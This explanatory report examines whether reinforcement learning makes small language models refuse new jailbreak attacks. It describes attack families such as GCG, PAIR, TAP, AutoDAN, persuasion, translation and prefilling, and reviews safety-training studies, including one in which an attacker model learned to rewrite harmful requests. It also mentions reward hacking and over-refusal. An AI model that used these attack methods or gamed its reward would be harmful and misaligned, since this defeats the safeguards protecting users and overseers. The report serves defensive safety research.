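# Does reinforcement learning from feedback make small language models safe against new kinds of attack?

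## What does reinforcement learning teach a model to refuse, and what counts as a new attack?

Reinforcement learning from feedback (RL) is a way of training a language model on its own answers. The model writes answers to a prompt, and a person, another model or a rule scores them. The training software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use RL to make chatbots helpful and to make them refuse requests for harmful help. People have found many ways to present such requests so that a model answers them anyway, and developers can train only against the ways they have thought of.

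Small models here are language models with up to about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Some look very safe. One mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, for instance, blocked every attack in its test. The strength of such evidence depends partly on what the training rewarded and partly on the sense in which the attacks were new.

### How a model answers, and who scores the answer

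A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one, usually at random using those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A model therefore refuses a given request with some probability, perhaps 99 times in 100, and reinforcement learning changes that probability.

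Even if a model refuses a harmful request 99 times in 100, the one time it doesn't can matter. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2-7B and had three judges label the answers harmful or safe. A judge can be a person, a classifier or a language model. One of the three, the language model Qwen3-30B, found no harmful answers. When they asked for 100 answers to each request, with the wording unchanged, the same judge found a harmful answer for half of the requests.

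Scores can be based on people's judgments. In the usual procedure, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Under the standard formula, a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the answers' scores. People would therefore pick A about 73% of the time if it scored one point higher than B, and about 88% of the time if it scored two points higher. Once trained, the reward model can score new answers without further human comparisons.

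The weakness comes from the instructions given to labellers. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, report that some labellers ranking answers about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. A reward model trained on such rankings passes this preference on to the language model.

A language model can also compare the answers, which is called AI feedback. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, people write a list of principles, and a model picks whichever of two answers better fits a given principle. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier than AI labels but less biased. For safety training, bias seems more worrying than noise, because a labelling model that cannot recognise a harmful answer in some unusual format will tend to miss it every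 time, and RL will then reinforce answers it should suppress.

Written rules leave less to the labeller's discretion. Mu and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, broke a safety policy down into statements that are true or false of an answer, such as that it contains a short apology, that it states an inability to comply, or that it criticises the user. A fixed language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement holds. The total reward is then

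R(total) = R(reward model) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where each φ is a number computed from the grader's estimates and each w is a weight that the researchers fitted on example answers. The policy wants a brief "hard" refusal for something like criminal advice, a more sympathetic "soft" refusal for self-harm, and compliance with everything harmless, including requests that merely mention a harmful subject. That last part guards against over-refusal, the refusing of harmless requests. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used such rewards since the launch of GPT-4.

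The grader still has to be capable enough to apply the rules correctly. Mu and colleagues tested graders on answers they had labelled by hand, and the smallest got 44% of the statements right while the largest got 94%. Accuracy is therefore a concern for anyone who trains a small model on a small budget with a small grader.

### GRPO, and why unanimous answers carry no lesson

The scores determine which answers training makes more likely, and by how much. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a 7-billion-parameter model in mathematics, compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. An older method, PPO, trains an additional model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO doesn't need that model, so it uses less memory.

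For each answer it computes an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In one example, a model samples eight answers to a harmful request. Two refuse and earn a reward of 1, and six comply and earn 0, so the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. For rewards of 0 and 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the standard deviation as √(k(G − k))/G, where k of the G answers earn 1. In this example, it is √12/8, or about 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each refusal (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each compliant answer (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

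The software then raises the probability of every token in the two refusals and lowers that of every token in the six other answers. All the tokens in an answer share the same advantage, so the software doesn't single out the words that express the refusal. A cap limits the size of each update, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a fixed reference copy.

A single refusal among eight answers would get +2.65, so each rare success gets more weight. But the update as a whole is smaller. Bay and Yearick prove that its length scales with the standard deviation, which is 0.33 for one refusal in eight, 0.43 for two and 0.5 for an even split, so the model changes most on requests it refuses about half the time.

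If all eight answers comply, every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the advantage to zero in that case. The same happens if all eight refuse. The model therefore learns nothing from the score, whether it handles a request perfectly or fails on it every time.

If the model refuses a request with probability p, and its answers are independent, the chance that a group of G answers contains both refusals and compliance is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out this formula in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*. For a group of eight answers, the chance is about 90% when p = 0.25 but under 8% when p = 0.01. When they applied plain GRPO to harmful prompts, with a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, half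 of the eight-answer groups contained only unsafe answers.

If a developer adds a strong new attack to the training set and the model never refuses it, GRPO has no refusal to reinforce, so training on the attack doesn't teach the model to refuse it. The result can be worse when the set-up includes a bonus for varied answers, because the bonus still applies when the reward doesn't favor any answer over another. On hard prompts, Chen and colleagues saw the rate of unsafe answers stay high while the unsafe answers became more diverse.

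A common efficiency measure makes the problem harder to see. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open RL training system that discards prompts whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch contains only prompts with mixed results. This is sensible for mathematics, but in safety training it would remove the most successful attacks, because the model refuses them in none of its sampled answers. A developer's statement that a model was trained on an attack may therefore mean little unless the developer also reports how often the model refused that attack at the start of training.

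*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) argues that GRPO can reinforce only behaviour a model already produces consistently, so earlier safety training limits the bad behaviour that later RL can find. The starting model therefore has a large effect on whether RL makes a model safer or more harmful.

### Imitation and preference pairs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate written example answers. For safety, the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals, and training raises the probability of each token in the refusal, given the request and the preceding tokens. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) lists SFT alongside GRPO as a standard way to teach a model safe behaviour. SFT works even when the model never refuses on its own, because the developer supplies the refusals. Chen and colleagues therefore add an SFT term to GRPO. On harmful prompts,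 their method also trains on a written safe answer, so the model still gets a training signal when every answer in the group is unsafe.

Plain SFT doesn't show a model what to avoid. It gives the model one acceptable answer, with no information about which of the many other answers it might have given are good or bad.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does include bad examples, because it trains on pairs of better and worse answers. It does not use a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to that of the worse one, measuring both against a copy of the model from before the training. The training objective depends only on the gap between these two measurements. Lambert describes a side effect in which the probability of both answers may fall, with the worse one falling further, and the lost probability may go to answers that are not in the training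 pairs. This is somewhat worrying for safety training because the pairs do not determine what those other answers are.

The methods also differ in where the training answers come from. According to *DeepSeekMath*, SFT uses a fixed set of selected answers, DPO uses answers sampled in advance from the SFT model, and GRPO uses fresh answers from the current model. GRPO therefore gives the model feedback on its current mistakes, including ones that emerged during training. This is a plausible reason to expect better behaviour on unfamiliar prompts, but only an experiment can show whether the advantage extends to attacks.

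Each of these methods changes the probabilities of answers to particular training prompts, and none contains a definition of harm that the model must learn. The change spreads to other prompts because the same parameters produce all the answers, but the formulas don't determine how far it spreads. A model might refuse because it detects the harm in a request or because it detects a few words typical of harmful requests, and its answers to the training prompts would look the same either way.

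### Three kinds of novelty

An attack can be new because it raises a harmful topic that the model's training did not cover. The example policy of Mu and colleagues covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. For a model trained only on those areas, political disinformation would be a new topic, even if the user asked for it bluntly. Testing the model on such requests shows whether its refusals extend beyond the topics in its training data.

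An attack can also be new because its style is new, even if its topic is familiar. An attack style is a way of presenting a harmful request so that a model trained to refuse it may answer. The model has learned to refuse the plain request, and the test is whether it still refuses when the request is presented in the new style.

An attack can also be new because of its setting, which may be another language, a conversation of many turns, or the use of tools. A model that uses tools can call a search engine or run a program, and the software adds the result to the model's input, so harmful instructions can reach the model through a web page as well as through the user. Safety training that consisted only of single questions in English includes no examples of these settings.

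These kinds of novelty can overlap. A request in Zulu is a new setting if it comes from a Zulu speaker, and a new attack style if someone translated it from English to get round a refusal, but the model may receive the same text in both cases. The distinction is still useful because success against one kind of novelty is weak evidence of success against another. For example, a model could refuse requests about weapons however they are disguised, yet never refuse requests for help with a kind of fraud that its training left out.

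Most experiments on small models concern attack styles, and the same named styles recur. The most useful distinction between them is whether the attack is adaptive, meaning adjusted in response to the model being tested, or prepared beforehand, perhaps on another model.

| Attack family | What it does | Adaptive? |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) | Searches for a string of tokens to append to the request, guided by a model's internal gradients | Yes, if the search runs on the tested model |
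| AutoDAN | Evolves a prompt through a genetic algorithm, with mutation and selection | Yes, if the search runs on the tested model |
| PAIR (prompt automatic iterative refinement) | Uses an attacker model that keeps revising the request in the light of the replies | Yes |
| TAP (tree of attacks with pruning) | Uses an attacker model that explores several lines of revision and drops the weak ones | Yes |
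| PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts) | Rephrases the request with techniques of persuasion | Usually not |
| Translation | Puts the request into another language, often one with little training text | No |
| Role-play | Places the request in a fictional scene or gives the model a character | Usually not |
| Many-shot | Puts many examples of an assistant complying before the request | Usually not |

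Copying a finished GCG string from one model to another is a much weaker test than repeating the search on the model being tested, though researchers who do either may report that they "tested GCG".

### New compared with what?

Researchers often call an attack "outside the training distribution", meaning that it is unlike the examples the model trained on. The phrase is clear only if they say which training data they mean. Before RL for safety, a small model has usually been through pretraining on a huge amount of text, SFT, and often a round of preference training. Any of these stages may have included published jailbreaks or refusals of them. Developers seldom release the complete data, and Lambert observes that large companies often keep the leading methods to themselves.

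This may matter in practice. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that two versions of GCG worked against GPT-3.5 Turbo but not against GPT-4o or Llama-3.1 70B. Llama-3.1 70B is far larger than the small models at issue here, and the sizes of the GPT models are undisclosed. Souly, Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer models may have been trained against GCG's attack strings, but nobody outside the companies can check this.

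From here on, a held-out attack means an attack style absent from the safety training being tested. The model may well have seen that style in earlier training, so a practical safeguard is to run the same attack on the same model before the RL stage. If the model already refused, the refusal can't be credited to RL. If it starts refusing only after RL, the improvement can at least be attributed to training that the researchers controlled.

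### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge finds that the attack obtained a harmful answer. If an attack draws a harmful answer to 12 of 50 requests, the rate is 24%. The rate counts requests, not answers, and many attacks get several tries at each request. Nguyen and colleagues show that if tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works on 1% of tries therefore succeeds on about 60% of requests if it gets 90 tries at each. In their comparison, PAIR could draw up to nine answers per request from the tested model, while GCG got one final answer, so the two rates do not measure quite the same thing.

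The rate also depends on what the judge accepts as harmful, and a judge can be wrong in either direction. Many early studies counted any answer that did not refuse. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for translation attacks on GPT-4 and found that the answers were mostly empty or incoherent. Their response was the StrongREJECT score, which takes the quality of the answer into account:

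score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8

Here r is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it did not, and s and c are the judge's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how specific and how convincing the answer is. If a model does not refuse and its answer gets 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, the score is (1 − 0)(4 + 3 − 2)/8 = 0.625. A refusal always scores 0. When the model does not refuse, the score ranges from 0 for the lowest marks on both scales to 1 for the highest.

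Some researchers report the average score, and others report an attack success rate, which is the share of answers that score above a cut-off. Nguyen and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.5. The answer in the example would count as a success, but an answer rated 3 on both scales would not, because it scores exactly 0.5. A model that gave such answers to every request would have an average score of 0.5 and an attack success rate of zero.

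The score falls just as much when a model is unable to help as when it refuses. Souly and colleagues tested attacks on Dolphin, a larger model trained not to refuse, and found that the attacks that were best at making other models comply tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. A model of 1.5 billion parameters is less capable to begin with, so it may score near zero on a difficult request without refusing.

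## Does reinforcement learning carry over to new attacks better than imitation does?

The claim that RL generalises better than SFT goes back to a 2023 study by Robert Kirk and colleagues. By 2025 it had been shortened to "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", the title of a paper by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues on synthetic tasks. Refusing a disguised request is a different skill from solving a puzzle, so the claim needs to be tested separately in safety training. A fair test would train copies of a single model on the same harmful requests by different methods, then test them all with styles of attack that were absent from the training. Each published comparison meets only some of these conditions.

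### Four ways of training one small model

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to addressing this question for a small model. The researchers used a method called TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety) to turn Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters, into a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking between two markers before it answers.

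TARS begins with a short round of imitation. The model trains on about 3,600 examples of reasoning and answers that DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, wrote in response to 1,000 harmful requests. These examples are meant to teach the format and leave the model with varied answers for RL to select from, so they don't have to be safe. Kim and colleagues also tried a heavier round of imitation, with a higher learning rate (the size of each training step) and twice as many passes through the data, but RL then produced worse models.

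Next comes GRPO, with eight answers to each prompt. For a harmful request, OpenAI's moderation classifier reads the answer and gives it a score from 0 to 1 in each of several categories, such as violence and hate. If m is the highest of these scores,

reward = 1 if m < 0.1, and 1 − m otherwise

so an answer with a top score of 0.3 earns 0.7. For a harmless request, a general-purpose reward model scores how well the answer does the task, again from 0 to 1. In both cases the reward is 0 if the reasoning markers are missing or out of order. Because m is a matter of degree, eight harmful answers will seldom tie. GRPO can then favour the least harmful of them even if the model never refuses, which it can't do when every harmful answer earns 0.

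Kim and colleagues compared TARS with three alternatives, using the same prompts and matching the training compute.

| Training | Answers the model learns from | Reasons first? | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARS | Its own, scored by the reward | Yes | 0.000001 |
| RL without reasoning | Its own, scored by the same reward | No | 0.000001 |
| SFT | Eight per prompt from DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.0003 |
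| DPO | Four better-and-worse pairs per prompt, ranked by the reward | Yes | 0.0003 |

Each method was trained on five mixtures of 2,000 prompts, in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were harmful. Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary requests, and the other half sounded harmful but weren't. Without harmless prompts in its training, the RL model learned to refuse almost everything.

The test used 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak benchmark, and four attacks (GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and PAP). The researchers ran the first three afresh against each trained model, so those attacks were adaptive. HarmBench's own classifier scored the responses. The researchers also measured how often each model complied with harmless but alarming-sounding requests from another benchmark, XSTest. Plotting safety against this compliance rate for the five mixtures gives a curve for each method.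 A method whose curve lies further out is safer at the same rate of compliance.

TARS had the best trade-off between safety and compliance. Averaged over the four attacks, RL without reasoning did better than SFT with reasoning. Training on a larger share of harmful prompts made the RL models safer and less compliant, while the SFT and DPO models barely changed. The warm-up alone made the model only slightly safer, so most of the gain came from the RL that followed.

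Kim and colleagues plot the curves and print some figures for the models whose training prompts were half harmful. Under PAIR, TARS blocked about 94% of attacks and SFT about 73%, counting only answers that followed completed reasoning, as nearly all did. Under GCG, combining their figures for completed and unfinished reasoning gives about 90% for TARS and 82% for SFT. With 400 requests, the 21-point gap under PAIR is too large to be explained by the choice of requests, though a second training run might have produced a different gap.

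### Why GCG and PAIR disagree

SFT with reasoning was safer than RL without reasoning under GCG but less safe under PAIR, a difference that the average over four attacks doesn't show. TARS, which uses both RL and reasoning, was the safest of the three under both attacks.

The likely explanation is where the researchers aimed GCG. The attack is designed to make the model begin its output with a harmful answer. In a reasoning model, the answer may come after a thousand tokens of thinking, and a search that reached that far would take too much compute. Kim and colleagues therefore aimed at the start of the reasoning. Sometimes the attack worked there, and the model wrote harmful text in place of its reasoning, then closed the reasoning and refused in its answer. The judge read only the text after the closing marker, so these attacks counted as failures.

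A model that doesn't reason has no such second chance. SFT's better result under GCG is therefore probably due more to the reasoning format than to imitation. PAIR works on the final answer, so it better shows the effect of the training methods. Under PAIR, RL did better than SFT even without reasoning.

The experiment has no SFT model that answers without reasoning, so the RL model that doesn't reason differs from the SFT model in both training method and reasoning. Comparing TARS with SFT is a better test of the training method, because both models reason.

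Even so, I would not read that comparison as a verdict on imitation.

The main reason to doubt the comparison between RL and SFT is SFT's learning rate. RL usually runs at a lower rate than SFT, so a gap between the two isn't alarming in itself. But the SFT model used for comparison was trained at ten times the rate of the TARS warm-up, and at three times the rate of the heavier warm-up, which had overfitted its data. Kim and colleagues tried two more versions of SFT. One kept the best eight of 16 DeepSeek-R1 answers, as ranked by the TARS reward, and the other trained for longer on the warm-up's harmful prompts. Neither became very safe, but both used learning rates of at least 0.0001. Kim and colleagues conclude that SFT's performance depended more on the learning rate than on the examples or the compute. The study still needs an SFT run at the TARS warm-up's learning rate as a control.

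The teacher may matter too, because DeepSeek-R1 does not always refuse harmful requests, and a model that imitates it may learn to comply with some of them. This would help explain why adding harmful prompts improved the SFT models so little.

### How new were the test attacks?

None of the four test attacks appears by name in the TARS training data, but some closely related attacks do. The harmful training prompts consisted of 800 from WildJailbreak (which draws on jailbreaks found in the wild), 400 from a content-safety dataset, and 800 that Kim and colleagues generated by attacking the warm-up model. They generated these with rainbow teaming, an automated search that fills a grid with the most effective prompts it can find. Their grid crossed ten kinds of harm with twelve attack styles, including role-play, hypotheticals, emotional manipulation, appeals to authority and gibberish.

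PAP relies on persuasion, including appeals to emotion and authority. PAIR can produce almost any wording but tends towards fiction. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, found that most of the PAIR attacks that beat their own models set up an invented role or scenario. GCG is the most plausible held-out attack, because the gibberish in the training grid did not come from a search using the model's gradients. TARS's lead over SFT was smaller under GCG (8 points) than under PAIR (21 points). Two attacks are too few to establish a pattern, but a smaller lead under GCG is what one would expect if part of RL's advantage came from making better use of familiar styles.

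The methods can still be compared despite the overlap, because they all trained on the same prompts. TARS is evidence that RL carries over better than this version of SFT from known attacks to new, adaptive attacks of related kinds. That is useful to developers, who normally train on whatever attacks are known. Because of the overlap, it is weaker evidence about styles of attack that nobody has thought of yet.

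### New questions are not new attacks

A second comparison uses larger reasoning models, at or near this report's upper size limit for small models. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B on the prompts of STAR-1, a safety dataset with written reasoning. The SFT models imitated STAR-1's answers, while the RL models wrote their own and had them scored by Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The RL training used REINFORCE++, which, like GRPO, needs no extra model to predict rewards.

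| Model | Benchmark | Before | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AttaQ | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIR-Bench | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | AttaQ | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIR-Bench | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

AttaQ contains provocative questions in seven categories of harm, and a reward model scores the answers. AIR-Bench covers 314 specific risks, and GPT-4o judges how often the model refuses. Higher scores mean safer answers on both benchmarks. RL scored higher than imitation in all four comparisons, by 0.02 or 0.03 on AttaQ and by 0.07 on AIR-Bench.

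These benchmarks test whether a model refuses new harmful questions, but not whether it keeps refusing under a new style of attack. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they used no targeted adversarial attacks. A model could do well on both benchmarks and still answer the same questions when someone puts them into a story.

There are other possible explanations for the scores. The RL models learned from Skywork's scores, which reflect a large amount of preference data that the SFT models never saw. AttaQ's scorer is also a preference model, so RL may partly have taught the models to write responses that such scorers rate highly. The larger gap on AIR-Bench, which uses a different kind of judge, counts against the second explanation. But AIR-Bench rewards refusal, and Jia and colleagues report no test of over-refusal. Their RL models kept their mathematical ability, so they don't refuse everything,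 but they may still refuse harmless questions about drugs or weapons.

The paper's own results suggest that the choice of SFT data matters far more than the choice between SFT and RL. Training the 7B model to imitate SafeChain, a different safety dataset, left its AttaQ score at 0.37. Using STAR-1 instead raised the score by 0.39, and switching from SFT to RL raised it by another 0.02. On Qwen3-8B, SafeChain lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.49. The SafeChain models trained for one pass and the STAR-1 models for five, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

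One advantage of RL seems to be that the model learns from its own answers, so it doesn't need a compatible teacher. SFT on STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score of Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, an IBM model with a different architecture, by only 0.02. Jia and colleagues suggest that STAR-1 suits the 7B model because both derive from DeepSeek-R1, and they found that the 7B model assigned higher probabilities to STAR-1's text than Granite did. RL also beat SFT on Granite in most categories.

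It does need a good reward. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO and Beyond*, describe reward hacking in safety training that relies on a learned reward model: the model finds ways to raise its score without behaving as the developers intended. Their remedy is to combine RL with training on fixed preference pairs, minimising

λ × (preference loss) + (1 − λ) × (RL loss)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The pairs hold the model to examples of good behaviour when the reward is wrong, and Haldar and colleagues found that the combination reduced reward hacking. So RL removes the dependence on a teacher's answers and puts a dependence on the scorer in its place.

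### The case for better examples

If SFT's results depend so heavily on its data, poor examples may explain why it does badly in some comparisons. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) make the most direct argument for this in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They trained models to play Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes onto targets, with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". They then renamed the commands and explained the new names in the prompt. After SFT on bare answers, a Qwen model solved 98% of puzzles with the old names and none with the new ones. When the prompt announced new names but the game still accepted the old ones, the model solved 93%. It could still play, but it had learned to ignore the instructions because they had never varied during training.

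Varying the names during training raised success with unfamiliar names to between 84% and 92%. Adding written reasoning to the examples raised it to between 97% and 100%, compared with 55% to 76% for GRPO.

That last comparison favors SFT, because Lin and colleagues list no RL run with varied names. Without varied names, SFT with reasoning scored 73%, 80% and 22% on three sets of new names, and RL scored 76%, 69% and 55%. On the second task, an arithmetic card game, the same Qwen model did better after SFT with reasoning than after RL on every variation, even without varied prompts. These results suggest that the two methods perform similarly when their prompts are equally narrow, and that variety helps SFT greatly. The experiment doesn't show how much variety would help RL.

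Refusal training often has the same uniformity, pairing blunt requests with near-identical apologies. Wang and colleagues tested whether richer examples would help. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had no chat or safety training and fine-tuned two copies on 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 harmless ones. One copy imitated direct refusals, while the other imitated refusals that came after written reasoning. GPT-4o produced that reasoning by following guidelines to think in steps, check the reasoning for safety, rate it, and let the rating decide the answer. The harmful requests were plainly worded, so none of the model's fine-tuning included the attack styles used in the test. This makes the study a cleaner test of new attacks than TARS.

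| Test | Attack success after direct refusals | Attack success after guided reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreak prompts shared online | 45.5% | 4% |
| Requests posed as coded messages | 58% | 0% |
| Requests in the past tense | 50% | 17% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% |
| PAIR | 96% | 68% |

Both copies learned by imitation from the same harmful requests, but their attack success rates differed by tens of percentage points on every held-out style. The content of the reasoning also mattered. In a smaller experiment, reasoning without the safety checks barely lowered the success rate of the jailbreak prompts shared online, from 31.5% with direct refusals to 30%. Adding self-criticism cut the success rate to 11%, and making the answer follow the safety rating cut it to 4.5%.

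Llama Guard 3, the classifier that judged the test, had also helped to select the reasoning examples, so any consistent errors it makes could favour the second copy. The gains were smaller when training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Guided reasoning reduced the success rate of persuasion attacks on that model only from 32% to 26%.

Wang and colleagues ran no RL, but one of their measurements is relevant to what RL could do. They sampled eight answers to each attack from the copy that had learned direct refusals, and counted the attack as a success only if all eight were harmful. The success rate for persuasion fell from 92% to 64%. GRPO would therefore have had at least one safe answer to reinforce in roughly a third of cases. In the rest, the model would have learned nothing from a reward of 0 or 1, because all eight answers would have received the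 same score.

Examples that aren't about refusal can also improve safety. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduced safe-role fine-tuning, in which most of the training text shows how an honest, kind and principled character would answer personality questionnaires and handle everyday situations, and only a small part consists of refusals. The baseline was ordinary SFT with the same 240 harmful questions and the same total amount of text, to within 0.3%, but with general conversation in place of the character's answers.

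The results depended on the model. When Pang and colleagues put harmful questions into jailbreak templates, the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 37% with ordinary SFT to 27% with the safe role on one test set, and from 30% to 14% on another. For Gemma2-2B, the rate fell from 15% to 4% on the first set. But it rose from 38% to 42% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 3% to 10% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which already had safety training.

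The gains were larger under prefilling, where the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer. The attack's average success rate fell from 43% to 17% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 65% to 23% on Gemma2-2B, but rose from 17% to 29% on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The safe role also reduced over-refusal. Llama-3.1-8B fully answered 54% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 30% after ordinary SFT. Both figures are low, so some of each model's apparent safety comes from refusing too much.

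Pang and colleagues include an RL comparison, but it is weak evidence. They trained one 4-billion-parameter model on 1% of an existing safety dataset for under four minutes on four processors. The attack success rate barely changed, from 37.2% to 37.4%, as one would expect from such a short run even if RL works well.

The length of training can also make SFT look worse than it is. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model, larger than the small models this report covers, to imitate long mathematical reasoning. Its scores in other subjects first fell and then recovered. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on a graduate-level science test, while one pass through 20,000 examples, with the same number of updates, gave 46.8%. Weaker models gained less and tended to copy the length of the reasoning without its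 substance, which may be what happened when a 1.5-billion-parameter model imitated DeepSeek-R1 in the TARS experiment. Reasoning also doesn't make a model safe by itself. Ren and colleagues found that the mathematical training made models less safe, because they began to find reasons to comply with harmful requests.

### What reinforcement learning can take credit for

TARS differs from its SFT counterpart in who writes the answers, the use of a reward and the learning rate. Together, these differences cut the success rate of PAIR from about 27% to about 6%, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The DPO models come closest to separating the effects. They used the reward but learned from a fixed set of answers, and they did worse than TARS. This hints that fresh answers matter, although the DPO models also had the same high learning rate as the SFT models, which could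 explain the gap. The contribution of reasoning is easier to isolate, because TARS and RL without reasoning used the same reward and training settings.

In Jia and colleagues' experiment, RL and its reward model together brought a modest improvement on new harmful questions and reduced dependence on a suitable teacher. The experiment doesn't show that RL improves resistance to attacks. The studies of guided reasoning and the safe role can't show that RL is unnecessary, since neither tested it seriously. They do show that SFT on direct refusals is a weak baseline, so outperforming it is little evidence about imitation in general.

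A more decisive experiment would save the answers that a model writes during RL, keep those with high rewards, and train a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them, with a carefully chosen learning rate. If the copy resisted held-out attacks as well as the RL-trained model did, the benefit of RL would come from finding good examples, which SFT could then teach. If the copy did worse, the benefit would come from the feedback on bad answers or from the constant updating. Lin and colleagues came close to this experiment with their puzzles, since their best SFT models imitated reasoning from a model that had been trained with RL.

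## Do the attacks used in training decide what carries over, and at what cost?

One safety study comes close to the experiment just described, in which a model imitates its own best answers from RL. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse disguised requests, first by RL and then by SFT on the best refusals it had learned to produce. The SFT started from the RL-trained model rather than a fresh copy, so the results can't separate the benefit of RL from that of imitation. The study is more informative about the training attacks. The researchers ran the whole procedure twice with different attacks, and the two models resisted very different kinds of attack.

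### An attacker with no examples to copy

A second model, the 14-billion-parameter Hermes 4, generated the attacks by rewriting harmful requests to get Llama to answer them. Researchers often give such an attacker known jailbreaks or a list of techniques to start with, but Markasserithodi and colleagues gave it only a general instruction to keep the intent of the request. It had to discover techniques through GRPO, which compared the rewards of eight rewrites of each request.

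The reward depended on the answer that the rewrite obtained:

reward = (1 − r) × (s + c)/2 × i

The letters r, s and c mean the same as in the StrongREJECT score, except that s and c run from 0 to 1. The new factor, i (intent), is a judge's rating from 0 to 1 of how well the answer serves the original request. An attacker can always get an answer by turning a harmful request into a harmless one, and i keeps such answers from scoring high. If one gets 0.9 for quality and 0.1 for intent, multiplying the two gives 0.09, whereas averaging them would give 0.5.

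The attacker came to rely heavily on fictional framings, which are also common in jailbreaks that people write.

### Why GRPO alone reached only 48%

The defender, Llama, then trained on about 800 plain harmful requests and about 800 rewrites that had already obtained harmful answers from it. It wrote six answers to each prompt. An answer that complied got a reward of 0. A refusal got 0.55, plus up to 0.45 in proportion to a rating of how well it gave reasons and pointed the user towards something safe.

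The reward gap between refusing and complying helps training only when a group contains both kinds of answer. Markasserithodi and colleagues chose the rewritten requests because the model complied with them, and the model already refused the plain requests. They describe the training signal as close to zero in both cases. But the quality rating could still differ between refusals, and GRPO magnifies small differences when it divides by the standard deviation. The plain requests, which were half of the training data, may therefore have taught the model how to word a refusal rather than when to refuse.

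After GRPO, the model refused 48% of the rewrites, up from none. So RL alone had not made it reliable even against the kind of attack it had just trained on.

For the SFT stage, the researchers sampled many of Llama's answers to each rewrite at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely answers more common, and kept the best refusal. Where Llama never refused, another model wrote the refusal. They added Llama's refusals of plain requests, along with helpful answers to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. All the results on held-out attacks come from the model that went through both stages, so we don't know how GRPO alone would have done on those attacks.

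### Five attacks that the defender had not trained on

The test used five attack families and 100 harmful requests from each of two datasets, BeaverTails and JailbreakBench. The figures are mean StrongREJECT scores, where lower means safer.

| Attack | BeaverTails, before | BeaverTails, after | JailbreakBench, before | JailbreakBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.629 | 0.451 | 0.705 | 0.565 |
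| TAP | 0.575 | 0.310 | 0.501 | 0.229 |
| AutoDAN | 0.618 | 0.304 | 0.509 | 0.128 |
| PAP | 0.472 | 0.241 | 0.646 | 0.298 |
| Translation | 0.091 | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.115 |

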